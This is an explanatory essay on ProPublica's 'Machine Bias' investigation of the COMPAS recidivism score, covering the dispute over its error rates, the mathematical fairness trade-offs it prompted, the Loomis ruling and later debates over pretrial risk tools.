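# The influence of "Machine Bias", by Jeff Larson and colleagues, on AI ethics, fairness research and policy

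## The investigation and the first dispute over its numbers, May to July 2016

On May 23, 2016, the nonprofit American newsroom ProPublica published "Machine Bias", an investigation of racial disparities in COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the following two years. They reported that the score made different kinds of mistakes about Black and white defendants. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants had received a higher-risk score almost twice as often as white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants had more often received a low score. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, denied that this amounted to bias. By the end of July, Northpointe,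 three criminal justice researchers and the reporters had each published an interpretation of the same data, and these interpretations did not agree.

### COMPAS and its use in Broward County

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is one of dozens of risk assessment tools, formulas that turn facts about a defendant into a predicted risk for judges or officials to use. Angwin and colleagues traced it to Tim Brennan, a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections program in Michigan. The two founded Northpointe in 1989 and sold the company to a Toronto conglomerate in 2011. It now trades as equivant. Besides risk, COMPAS rates nearly two dozen "needs", such as substance abuse and social isolation, that might guide treatment. Brennan testified in a Wisconsin case that he had not designed it for sentencing, though he had gradually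 become less opposed to its use in court.

Defendants answer some of the questionnaire's 137 items, and the rest are filled in from criminal records. The items cover topics such as whether a parent went to jail, how many friends take drugs, and whether a hungry person has a right to steal. None is about race. The calculation is a trade secret. The day before publication, Northpointe gave ProPublica the basics of the formula, which includes education and employment, but withheld the rest. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a rebuttal of a January 2018 study, most of the 137 items measure needs and are not used in the risk score. The risk score is a whole number from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) describes a low score on one of the scales as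 clearly below average. Such a score ranks a person against other people and does not give a probability of arrest.

Broward County adopted the scores in 2008 to relieve its crowded jails, and used them in deciding whether to release or detain defendants before trial. Staff scored nearly everyone soon after booking, except people facing capital charges, and passed the scores to the judges. It is uncertain how much the scores affected their decisions. John Hurley, the judge who oversaw most of the hearings, told the reporters that he had not relied on COMPAS in a couple of years. ProPublica found only a slight correlation between higher scores and longer pretrial detention, and noted that poverty could explain it, since poorer defendants struggle to pay bond.

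The story's most serious example came from Wisconsin, where courts used the scores at sentencing. The county did not use them that way. Paul Zilly had agreed to a plea deal for stealing a lawnmower, with a recommended year in county jail. The judge saw his COMPAS scores, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. The judge later cut the term to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without the score. Another defendant, Eric Loomis, was then challenging such uses before the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The story thus presented statistics about bail in one county alongside accounts of prison terms in another state, and the statistics do not measure what happened at sentencing.

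Four people share the credit for the work. Angwin, a senior reporter, is the story's first author, followed by Larson, ProPublica's data editor. Mattu was a contributing researcher and Kirchner a senior reporting fellow. The methods article published the same day, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), lists Larson first, followed by Mattu, Kirchner and Angwin. A day later, mathbabe's *ProPublica report* (2016), a post on the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's blog, named only Angwin and Larson as the writers.

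### The data and the tables

Northpointe's 2009 study had found the score about equally predictive for Black and white men, and researchers at Florida State University had reached a similar conclusion about Broward in 2010. Neither group had checked whether people of one race were more likely to be wrongly scored as high risk. Larson and colleagues set out to check this with a simple cross-tabulation from a 2006 study of another risk tool.

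The reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom the Broward sheriff's office had scored in 2013 and 2014. They dropped scores from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people assessed pretrial. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. Typing errors in the records produced some false matches, and the reporters found an error rate of 3.75 percent in a random sample of 400 cases.

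The reporters defined recidivism, or reoffending, as a new arrest within two years, not counting traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court date. They took the two-year period from Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which gives it as the period the score covers. They counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk" because, according to the same guide, both "garner more interest from supervision agencies" than low ones. They believed they had two full years of information for 7,214 people, although *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later reported a mistake in how they had applied that window. The Black and white defendants in this group divide as follows.

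| Defendants | Low score | Higher-risk score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

Every number in the dispute about errors comes from these eight counts. The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest who had a higher-risk score. It was 805 out of 1,795 for Black defendants, or 45 percent, and 349 out of 1,488 for white defendants, or 23 percent. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest who had a low score. It was 532 out of 1,901 for Black defendants, or 28 percent, and 461 out of 966 for white defendants, or 48 percent. A score has error rate balance if both rates are the same for both groups, and COMPAS did not meet that standard.

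The columns, however, show similar results for the two groups. Of the 2,174 Black defendants with a higher-risk score, 1,369 (63 percent) had a new arrest, as did 505 (59 percent) of the 854 white defendants with such a score. A score has predictive parity when these shares are the same in every group, and COMPAS came close. The base rate, the share of a group with a new arrest regardless of score, was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

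ProPublica used the figure of 61 percent in two senses. The body of the story correctly gives it as the share of all higher-risk defendants who had a new arrest (2,035 of 3,317). A chart caption and the methods article instead give it as how often COMPAS "correctly" predicted recidivism. That measure must also count the low scores that turned out right, which makes it 4,716 of 7,214, or about 65 percent. The story's comparison with a coin flip confuses the same two measures. Since 45 percent of all defendants had a new arrest, the same share would be expected in a group flagged at random, so 61 percent is a larger improvement on chance than it sounds, though still a modest one.

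### What the regression adds

The reporters anticipated the objection that Black defendants scored higher because they had longer records. They answered it with a logistic regression, a model that estimates how several factors together change the odds of an outcome, in this case a medium or high score. The factors were race, sex, age band, number of prior offenses, seriousness of the charge, and whether the defendant was arrested again within two years. With the other factors held constant, they wrote, Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

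The 45 percent figure applies less generally than that sentence suggests. Across 6,172 defendants, the coefficient for being Black was 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a higher score by *e*^0.477, or about 1.61. Converting this to a change in probability requires a baseline, and the published figure follows from the model's constant, −1.526, which represents a white man between 25 and 45, charged with a felony, with no prior offenses and no later arrest. His predicted chance of a higher score is 18 percent, while that of an otherwise identical Black man is 26 percent, or 1.45 times as high. Larson used the same type of conversion in code he posted as thejefflarson (2018). For a defendant who already had an even chance of a higher score, the same coefficient raises the chance to 62 percent, a relative increase of less than a quarter.

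The regression shows that a gap in scores remained after these adjustments, but not that the formula uses race or that race caused the gap. It omits employment and education, which COMPAS takes into account, and its three broad age bands control only crudely for age, the strongest predictor the reporters found. Controlling for later arrest also does not hold underlying risk constant, because two people with the same outcome may have had quite different risks.

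### Northpointe's reply and the academic critique

Northpointe answered with a 37-page technical report. According to equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe argued that the reporters had chosen statistics that ignore base rates, and that the right statistics showed no bias. The company proposed two tests and held that COMPAS passed both. Under "accuracy equity", the score should rank people by risk equally well within each race. Under predictive parity, a higher-risk score should mean the same thing whoever receives it.

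The argument starts from what a judge knows at a bail hearing, which is the score but not the future, so the useful measure is how often a higher-risk score turns out to be wrong. In ProPublica's own table, that rate is 37 percent for Black defendants and 41 percent for white defendants, a small difference that runs against the charge of bias. The false positive rate instead covers only people with no new arrest, whom nobody can identify at the hearing. Northpointe regarded the gap in that rate as the natural result of scoring two groups with different levels of risk. Brookings' *Are criminal risk assessment scores racist* later supported this view, arguing that a group with more recidivism gets higher scores on average and will "mechanically" have more false positives.

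ProPublica and Northpointe calculated different percentages from the same table. ProPublica worked along the rows, calculating how defendants who did or did not reoffend had been scored, while Northpointe worked down the columns, calculating what share of defendants with each score reoffended. Both sets of percentages are correct. Researchers soon proved that an imperfect score cannot give equal percentages across groups on both measures when the groups reoffend at different rates.

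A second critique came from outside the company. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp published *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* in the journal *Federal Probation* in September 2016, after a draft had circulated. They said they endorsed neither COMPAS nor the use of risk scores at sentencing. They worried that a faulty story would turn policymakers against tools that predict better than unaided professional judgment and might help reduce imprisonment.

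The most fundamental of Flores and colleagues' five objections was that ProPublica had not applied psychologists' existing professional standards for detecting bias in a test. Under those standards, a test is biased if the same score predicts different outcomes for different groups. A difference in average scores is not evidence of bias. Flores and colleagues checked for bias in this sense using 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data. The probability that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest had a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one was 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants. In the low-risk category, 35 percent of Black and 29 percent of white defendants had a new arrest. The figures were 56 and 53 percent in the medium-risk category, and 75 and 73 percent in the high-risk category. Once they took the score into account, race did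 not improve the prediction by a statistically significant amount.

Their other objections vary in strength. They were right that the reporters had made too much of one result that missed the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.0578), although the finding about error rates does not depend on it. They also argued that ProPublica was wrong to test the recidivism scales on pretrial defendants because Northpointe had built them for people on probation or parole. That is a fair warning about the tool, but Broward County was using those scales on pretrial defendants, and ProPublica tested that use.

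The complaint about merging medium and high scores was the weakest of the criticisms. When Flores and colleagues counted only high scores as a positive prediction, false positive rates fell to 14 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, but the ratio between them grew from about two to almost three.

Both sides measured reoffending with arrest records, and neither could determine how closely arrests matched actual offending. If the police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, equal arrest rates at each score do not mean equal offending, and ProPublica also misclassified some people as false negatives or true positives. Flores and colleagues listed the reliance on arrests among their limitations. Larson and colleagues had quoted an earlier Canadian study that made the same point.

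### ProPublica's answer

ProPublica's *July 2016 Archive* (2016) lists two replies to the company, one for general readers and one technical. Angwin and Larson wrote the general one, according to the byline in H2O's online casebook *Ethics and Governance of AI* (2019). Angwin also annotated the paper by Flores and colleagues, and ProPublica published her annotations.

In its general reply, ProPublica addressed the company's argument that more Black defendants should be expected in the higher-risk group because, as a group, they are more likely to be arrested for new crimes. The reporters called this true, "but not the whole story". They asked readers to consider the defendant's position, especially that of someone who would not go on to commit a crime. Such a person was far more likely to get a higher-risk score if Black. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told them that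 a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective, but "from the perspective of a criminal defendant it could be biased". This is the strongest part of the reply because it defends the choice of measure on grounds of fairness, and no statistical standard can settle what is fair.

Angwin and Larson also argued that COMPAS rated too many Black defendants as higher risk (59 percent, when only 51 percent had a new arrest) and too few white defendants (35 percent, when 39 percent had a new arrest). This argument depends on which scores count as higher risk. If only high scores count, the share of Black defendants rated higher risk falls to 27 percent, according to the tables of Flores and colleagues, far below the share with a new arrest.

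The reply contains a slip on the point in dispute. It gives 45 percent as the share of Black "higher risk" defendants who were misclassified, and 23 percent as the share for comparable white defendants. Those figures are the shares of defendants with no new arrest who had been rated higher risk. Among defendants rated higher risk, 37 percent of Black defendants and 41 percent of white defendants had no new arrest, and these figures favor Northpointe.

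ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* addressed the company's objections one at a time. The reporters conceded one error, overlapping time intervals for four of 10,985 people, which they said changed nothing. On base rates, they pointed to the regression and to the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a higher-risk score raises the odds of a new arrest. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. From this they concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, but their own table contradicts this because white defendants started from lower odds. A higher score raised the odds for white defendants from 0.65 to about 1.45 (0.65 × 2.23), a probability of 59 percent. For Black defendants, it raised the odds from 1.06 to about 1.70 (1.06 × 1.61), or 63 percent.

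Larson was still defending the analysis in public in early August, when he commented on a reanalysis that the data scientist Abe Gong had posted as abegong (2016). Larson showed that Gong had used the score for violent crime by mistake, and argued that the tool should be judged by thresholds because officials treat people above the line differently. Gong accepted the correction and thanked him for drawing attention to the issue. He then asked whether Larson meant that COMPAS was statistically biased or that it was unfair in some other sense. Larson referred him to the published articles. Gong replied that he had read them all more than once, that ProPublica and Northpointe were not addressing each other's arguments, and that the reporters had never defined "bias".

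## How the published data shaped fairness research, 2016 to 2026

Computer scientists were already debating what makes an algorithm biased when Gong put the question to Larson. On December 12, 2014, seventeen months before "Machine Bias", Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas held a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The announcement, NIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2014), cited a White House review of big data from earlier that year and growing anxiety about automated decisions in fields such as employment and policing. O'Neil attended the workshop and described it in mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). She recalled that when she left her job in 2011 to study such questions, nobody else seemed to be thinking about them.

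Research on algorithmic fairness began before "Machine Bias" was published in 2016. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites a 2010 method for removing discrimination from classifiers and a 2012 formal definition of fair treatment. The investigation "helped propel" the field, as the economist Matias Barenstein wrote in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. ProPublica gave researchers a public dispute centered on a mathematical problem and a file of data on real defendants that anyone could download.

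### The attempt to remove the disparity

Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, first hoped to reduce the false positives without making a higher-risk score less reliable. "We thought, can we fix it?" he told Angwin and Larson for their December 2016 follow-up, *Racial Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable*. He downloaded ProPublica's data with his student Manish Raghavan and the Harvard economist Sendhil Mullainathan, and they concluded that no fix was possible. By September 2016 they had posted a general proof in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*.

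The papers support the reporters' claim that their work mattered, though the reporters had an obvious interest in making it. Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon, set out to explain ProPublica's error rates and tested her results on its data. Kleinberg and colleagues gave COMPAS as the first of three motivating examples, the others being online advertising and medical testing.

Angwin and Larson counted four research teams that had independently reached the same conclusion, adding a Stanford team and the team of Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro. Including Hardt's team was generous because, as Kleinberg and colleagues explained, it did not require scores to mean the same thing in every group. Without that requirement it is possible to equalize the error rates, and Hardt's team showed how.

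### Why the two standards conflict

Chouldechova's proof needs only arithmetic. Take a group of *N* defendants with base rate *p*, so that *pN* of them have a new arrest. The tool rates *pN* × (1 − false negative rate) of these people as higher risk. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of all higher-risk defendants who have a new arrest. For each higher-risk defendant with a new arrest, there are then (1 − PPV)/PPV without one. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people with no new arrest gives the rate:

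False positive rate = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − false negative rate)

In ProPublica's data, the base rate of new arrests was 51.4 percent for Black defendants and 39.4 percent for white defendants, which gives odds of 1.06 and 0.65. If a tool had a positive predictive value (PPV) of 61 percent and a false negative rate (FNR) of 35 percent for both groups, (1 − PPV)/PPV would be 0.64 and 1 − FNR would be 0.65. Multiplying these two factors by each group's odds gives false positive rates of about 44 percent for Black defendants and 27 percent for white defendants. The actual rates were 45 and 23 percent. The gap was wider because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who went on to a new arrest. Unequal base rates therefore force a disparity in at least one of the three measures, but they do not determine its exact size.

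The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if a higher-risk rating is never wrong, as with perfect prediction, because both groups then have a PPV of 100 percent and a false positive rate of zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues studied probability scores instead of a single cutoff, and they set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.6, 60 percent have a new arrest, and likewise for every other score.
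- Balance for the negative class: people with no new arrest have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with a new arrest have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend error rate balance to scores. Calibration is stricter than Chouldechova's version, which requires only that people with the same score be equally likely to be rearrested, regardless of group. COMPAS scores are ranks, so the tool could meet the stricter condition only after someone replaced each rank with a probability.

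When scores are calibrated, a group's scores add up to the number of its members with a new arrest. If *p* is the group's base rate, *x* is the average score of those without a new arrest and *y* is the average score of those with one, then (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which rearranges to 1 − *y* = *x*(1 − *p*)/*p*. With the Broward base rates, the right-hand side is 0.94*x* for Black defendants and 1.54*x* for white defendants. The balance conditions require the same *x* and *y* in both groups, which is possible only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, meaning perfect prediction, or if the base rates are equal. A score that nearly meets all three conditions needs nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result applies to any way of assigning scores, including a panel of human judges.

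The headline on the December article overstated the theorem. It shows that some disparity is inevitable, but an agency can choose which one, and the dispute was over whether either counts as "bias".

### Choosing which disparity to accept

Chouldechova wrote that a designer could keep positive predictive value (PPV) equal and also equalize the false positive rates by letting the false negative rates differ. In Broward, this would mean giving low scores to about 70 percent of the Black defendants who went on to a new arrest, compared with 28 percent under COMPAS. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let PPV differ, for instance by setting a separate cutoff for each group.

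Chouldechova tried equalizing the error rates in the Broward data and told Angwin and Larson the result. Among higher-risk Black defendants, 69 percent were arrested again, up from 63 percent, compared with an unchanged 59 percent of higher-risk white defendants. The reporters presented this as a gain in accuracy, but a higher cutoff will usually raise that percentage because it leaves only the people with the highest scores. It also misses more people who are later arrested. To match the unchanged false negative rate for white defendants, the rate for Black defendants would have to rise from 28 to 48 percent. Chouldechova said "you would have to treat people differently", since a Black and a white defendant with the same score could be placed in different risk categories.

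She cares about error rates because of how officials use the score. If a higher-risk rating adds a fixed penalty, Black defendants with no new arrest receive a larger average penalty than white defendants with no new arrest. The difference equals the fixed penalty times the gap in false positive rates. At ProPublica's rates, a rating that added a year in jail would mean about two and a half more months, on average, for these Black defendants than for their white counterparts. Differences in criminal record do not fully explain the gap. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge.

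Srebro made a related moral argument to the reporters, saying that under predictive parity one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues took no side, but they identified a drawback of giving up calibration, which is that a judge has a reason to consider race if the same score means a different risk in each group.

### From workshop to conference

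In February 2018 the workshop grew into a conference. The organizers of FAT* (2018) expected more than 450 academics, policymakers and practitioners at New York University's law school. Benthall (2018), in *Critical reflections on FAT* 2018*, explained that the asterisk was a wildcard, showing that the conference had a wider scope than the earlier workshops on machine learning, recommender systems and other topics. The conference took its present name, FAccT, immediately after its 2020 meeting. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), by researchers affiliated with the conference, analyzed its themes and gathered members' recommendations for its future.

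The organizers credited the earlier workshops, and Barocas, who had helped run the 2014 workshop, was still on the committee in 2019. The clearest link to ProPublica is Chouldechova, who was program co-chair that year, according to ACM FAccT's *2019 Committees*. The workshop series had begun in 2014 and might well have become a conference without ProPublica's article.

The article more plausibly affected how many people joined the field and what they worked on. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who was part of this community, wrote in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that once biased algorithms became newsworthy, demand for further investigations rose, and those investigations drew more attention. Within a few years, the idea that an algorithm could be biased went from a fringe view to a near consensus. He credits this to a coalition of civil rights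 groups, academics and journalists, with ProPublica's work as a prominent example.

### The Broward data as a benchmark

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) covers 558 articles on fairness from seven major conferences and more than twenty workshops, from 2014 to June 2021. The COMPAS data published with "Machine Bias" appeared in 81 of them, about one in seven. Only Adult, an extract from a 1994 US census survey, appeared more often, with 118. German Credit came third with 35, and more than 100 datasets appeared only once.

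Many of these researchers wanted to test a new method rather than study bail. They needed a table with a protected attribute, a prediction and an outcome, and ProPublica's was free and well known. Fabris and colleagues doubted that any of the three leading datasets was suitable as a general-purpose benchmark, citing contrived prediction tasks, noise, coding mistakes and the age of the data. They also cited Bao and colleagues, who examined the sources of bias in the COMPAS data and warned in 2021 against using the data without its context.

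An error in ProPublica's two-year recidivism file went unreported for three years. The arrest records ended around April 1, 2016, so nobody scored after April 1, 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica correctly dropped these people if they had no new arrest, but wrongly kept those who had one. Barenstein found 998 defendants who should have been excluded, and including them made the number of people with a new arrest 44 percent too high.

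| Measure | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, all defendants | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Base rate, Black defendants | 51% | 43% |
| Base rate, white defendants | 39% | 30% |
| Higher-risk defendants with a new arrest, Black | 63% | 55% |
| Higher-risk defendants with a new arrest, white | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate, Black | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| False positive rate, white | 23.5% | 23.5% |

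Correcting the error does not change the false positive rates, because they cover only people with no new arrest, and the error added nobody to that group. False negative rates barely change, because the 998 people it added had much the same mix of scores as others with a new arrest. ProPublica's main finding therefore holds. But the score looks worse, because 48 percent of all defendants rated higher-risk had no new arrest, rather than 39 percent.

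The incompatibility also holds with the corrected base rates. If both groups have a PPV of 52 percent and a false negative rate of 37 percent, Chouldechova's formula gives false positive rates of about 44 and 25 percent. Northpointe and Flores et al. had both used the same data to criticize ProPublica's analysis, and neither noticed the mistake.

### What an age-only rule shows

In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) used the Broward data to question the error-rate measure. They tested a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or younger and nobody else. The rule does not use race, but its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. The gaps arise because the Black defendants were younger, with a median age of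 27, compared with 33 for white defendants.

The paper's abstract overstates the result when it describes a model based on age alone as being as "unfair" as COMPAS. The gaps under COMPAS are roughly twice as large as under the age model, and the body of the paper acknowledges that COMPAS seems more unfair. Citing earlier work, the paper adds that a simple model combining age with the number of prior offenses does match COMPAS.

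Anyone who calls COMPAS unfair because of its error rates must therefore say the same of a rule based on two ordinary facts about a defendant, or explain the difference. The gaps can still do harm, because Chouldechova's calculation of unequal penalties also applies to a rule based on age. But nobody can tell from unequal error rates whether a tool's designers did anything wrong. Rudin and colleagues concluded that courts should demand transparency first, because people need to see a rule to argue about its fairness instead of guessing.

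### The question that disparities left out

Narayanan raises an objection that better data would not resolve. He asks whether it would be just to use COMPAS to decide who stays in jail before trial if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. He calls detention based on predicted risk "precrime" and notes that scholars have long disputed whether it is legitimate for anyone. Critics also object that defendants cannot understand or challenge their scores, and that heavy use of jail harms the communities detainees come from. Narayanan argues that comparisons between groups came to dominate the debate at the expense of such objections.

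He presents "Machine Bias" as an example of this way of thinking, and gives other reasons why the approach appealed to people. Computer scientists could turn group disparities into well-defined technical problems, and legal scholars could apply existing discrimination law to them. Companies found fairness less threatening than calls for systemic reform. In hiring, he argues, vendors advertised that their software had passed bias audits but never allowed independent tests of whether it could predict job performance.

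The published data probably made statistical disparities more appealing to study, because anyone with a table of scores, races and arrests can calculate them in an afternoon. Those calculations cannot settle whether a state may jail people for crimes they have not committed. "Machine Bias" had a wider scope that included the secret formula and Zilly's rejected plea deal, and Chouldechova wrote that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Much of the narrower focus on statistics came later, from researchers' choices about what to study.

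Researchers can also use numbers to study whether risk tools can justify detention. Narayanan cites a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. Respondents dreaded even short jail stays so much that Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detention. If they are right, equalizing a tool's errors across groups would not make it suitable for deciding whom to detain.

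Narayanan also acknowledges some achievements of the fairness movement. Amazon scrapped a gender-biased résumé screener, Facebook changed its ad targeting, and British police revised a tool over concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighborhoods. He writes that none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it. He admits that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay deeper reforms. His evidence supports the claim that disparities got most of the attention, but it does not show that the other objections would have fared better without that focus. Still, his list of successes is short for a decade of work, and none of the three concerns pretrial detention.

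### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Meeting common definitions of fairness, such as equal error rates, appears to require giving up some public safety, as the Stanford team, led by Sam Corbett-Davies, argued in 2017. A single cutoff selects the people with the highest predicted risk, whereas separate cutoffs replace some of them with people at lower risk.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reject this argument. They point out that these studies measure accuracy against arrest records, so if the records are racially skewed, a fairer model may lose only the ability to reproduce the skew. They argue that it could even predict violent crime better. Chouldechova had raised a similar doubt, noting that in 2015 the police cleared only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes.

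Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also report that common models worsen the bias in the data, and they extend this finding to COMPAS. But they mistakenly describe the Broward file as COMPAS's training data. ProPublica compiled the file from records of people whom COMPAS had already scored, so researchers cannot use it to measure how much bias the company's formula added beyond the bias already in its training data.

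Popoola and Sheppard (2026) are less hopeful in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications. They describe the tensions between fairness, accuracy and explainability as structural, and not just engineering trade-offs. Part of the disagreement comes from treating the mathematical conflict and the flawed records as one problem. Chouldechova's formula holds for any outcome, so it would still apply with better records, but better records could change the base rates. If Black and white defendants offend at more similar rates than their arrests suggest, the conflict between the two standards is smaller than it looks in the Broward data, though nobody can say by how much.

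## Courts, pretrial reform and AI rules, 2016 to 2026

The Wisconsin Supreme Court was already considering Eric Loomis's challenge to COMPAS when ProPublica published "Machine Bias". The court had heard his appeal on April 5, 2016, and decided it on July 13, seven weeks after publication. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the justices cited the investigation as a reason for caution but ruled, without dissent, that judges could still consider the scores at sentencing.

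### What the court took from ProPublica

Prosecutors had charged Loomis with five counts over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, for pretrial, general and violent recidivism. The trial judge, Scott Horne, ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk scores. He imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. But the presentence report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone went to prison.

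Loomis argued that Horne's use of the scores violated his right to due process. He said that he could not check their accuracy because the formula was secret, that they described groups rather than him as an individual, and that they took his gender into account. None of these grounds concerned race, but the court addressed it when discussing accuracy. It quoted the finding in ProPublica's methods article that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk much more often than white ones. The justices noted that Northpointe disputed the analysis. They also cited a 2015 law review article and a 2008 study of two risk tools, and added in a footnote that they endorsed none of the research.

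The court then required every presentence report containing COMPAS scores to carry five warnings:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
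- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Risk tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections officials' decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The warning about race mentions only how often the scores classify minority offenders as higher risk and leaves out ProPublica's main finding, the gap in false positive rates. That finding also concerned pretrial scores, not scores used at sentencing.

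### Why the court still allowed the scores

The justices reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his COMPAS report and argue that other evidence contradicted the scores. This only partly answers his complaint about secrecy, because a defendant can confirm every answer and still not know whether the formula gives one too much weight. On individualized sentencing, the court held that more information helps a judge as long as the score does not decide the outcome. It accepted the use of gender because men and women reoffend at different rates, and found no proof that Horne had relied on gender. Horne had also said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

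Under the ruling, judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may consider a score when deciding whether a person can live safely in the community under supervision, but it cannot be the determining factor, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. In practice the permitted and prohibited uses are hard to separate, because a judge who considers someone too dangerous to supervise in the community will usually choose prison. In ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016), Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, praised the opinion's detail but expected that a high score would still make a minimum sentence or an alternative to prison much less likely.

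*State v. Loomis*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, called the warnings "likely ineffectual" because they mention critical studies without naming them or explaining how serious the criticisms are, so judges cannot know how much to discount a score. It also cited research on anchoring, the tendency to base a judgment on an available figure even when that figure is poor. The prediction that the warnings would have little effect on judges is plausible, but the comment offered no data on sentences after the ruling. It proposed stricter measures, such as excluding tools whose makers keep their methods secret.

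Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court had struggled to understand COMPAS. She criticized her colleagues for refusing to let Northpointe file a brief, saying the court "needed all the help it could get".

### Reformers turn against risk scores

ProPublica's data was more directly relevant to bail. Under cash bail, a defendant pays the court to go free until trial and gets the money back when the case ends. People who cannot afford bail stay in jail or pay a bail bond company a nonrefundable fee, typically 10 to 15 percent of the bail amount. Many reformers wanted to replace this system with risk scores, so that judges would release people who posed little risk whether or not they had money.

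Some officials had concerns about race and risk assessment before 2016. King County, Washington, rejected pretrial risk tools in 2012, partly because it feared they would perpetuate racial disparities. In August 2014, US Attorney General Eric Holder warned that such assessments might worsen unjust disparities in the criminal justice system.

In 2018, more than 100 civil rights, digital justice and community groups urged local governments not to replace cash bail with pretrial risk assessment tools. The Leadership Conference's announcement, *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*, does not mention ProPublica. Monique Dixon of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund argued that biased policing skews the data and makes Black and brown people look riskier than white people. David Robinson of Upturn, a technology policy group, objected that data on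 missed court dates and failed drug tests cannot predict whether someone will flee or hurt anyone.

The Brooklyn Community Bail Fund, which pays bail for people who cannot afford it, reported that New York City's tool had rated 88 percent of the fund's clients as moderate or high risk and had not recommended their release, yet 95 percent attended every court date. These clients may differ from other defendants, but the figures suggest that the tool would have kept many people in jail who would have returned to court.

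The groups also set conditions for places that already used such tools, and did not demand an immediate end to all of them. They called for strict limits on detention and fuller hearings. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018), which had supported the development of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool, responded that it shared many of these goals and maintained that risk assessment could help reduce unjust detention.

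The Pretrial Justice Institute, a nonprofit that had promoted risk tools as part of bail reform, changed its position in February 2020. It wrote in its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* that the tools rely on data shaped by structural racism and deepen racial inequity. It also admitted that under its strategy some places had released many more people but many others had not, and that racial disparities had persisted in both. The institute had always opposed using the scores to decide whom to detain, and it now also opposed using them to set release conditions such as curfews and electronic monitoring.

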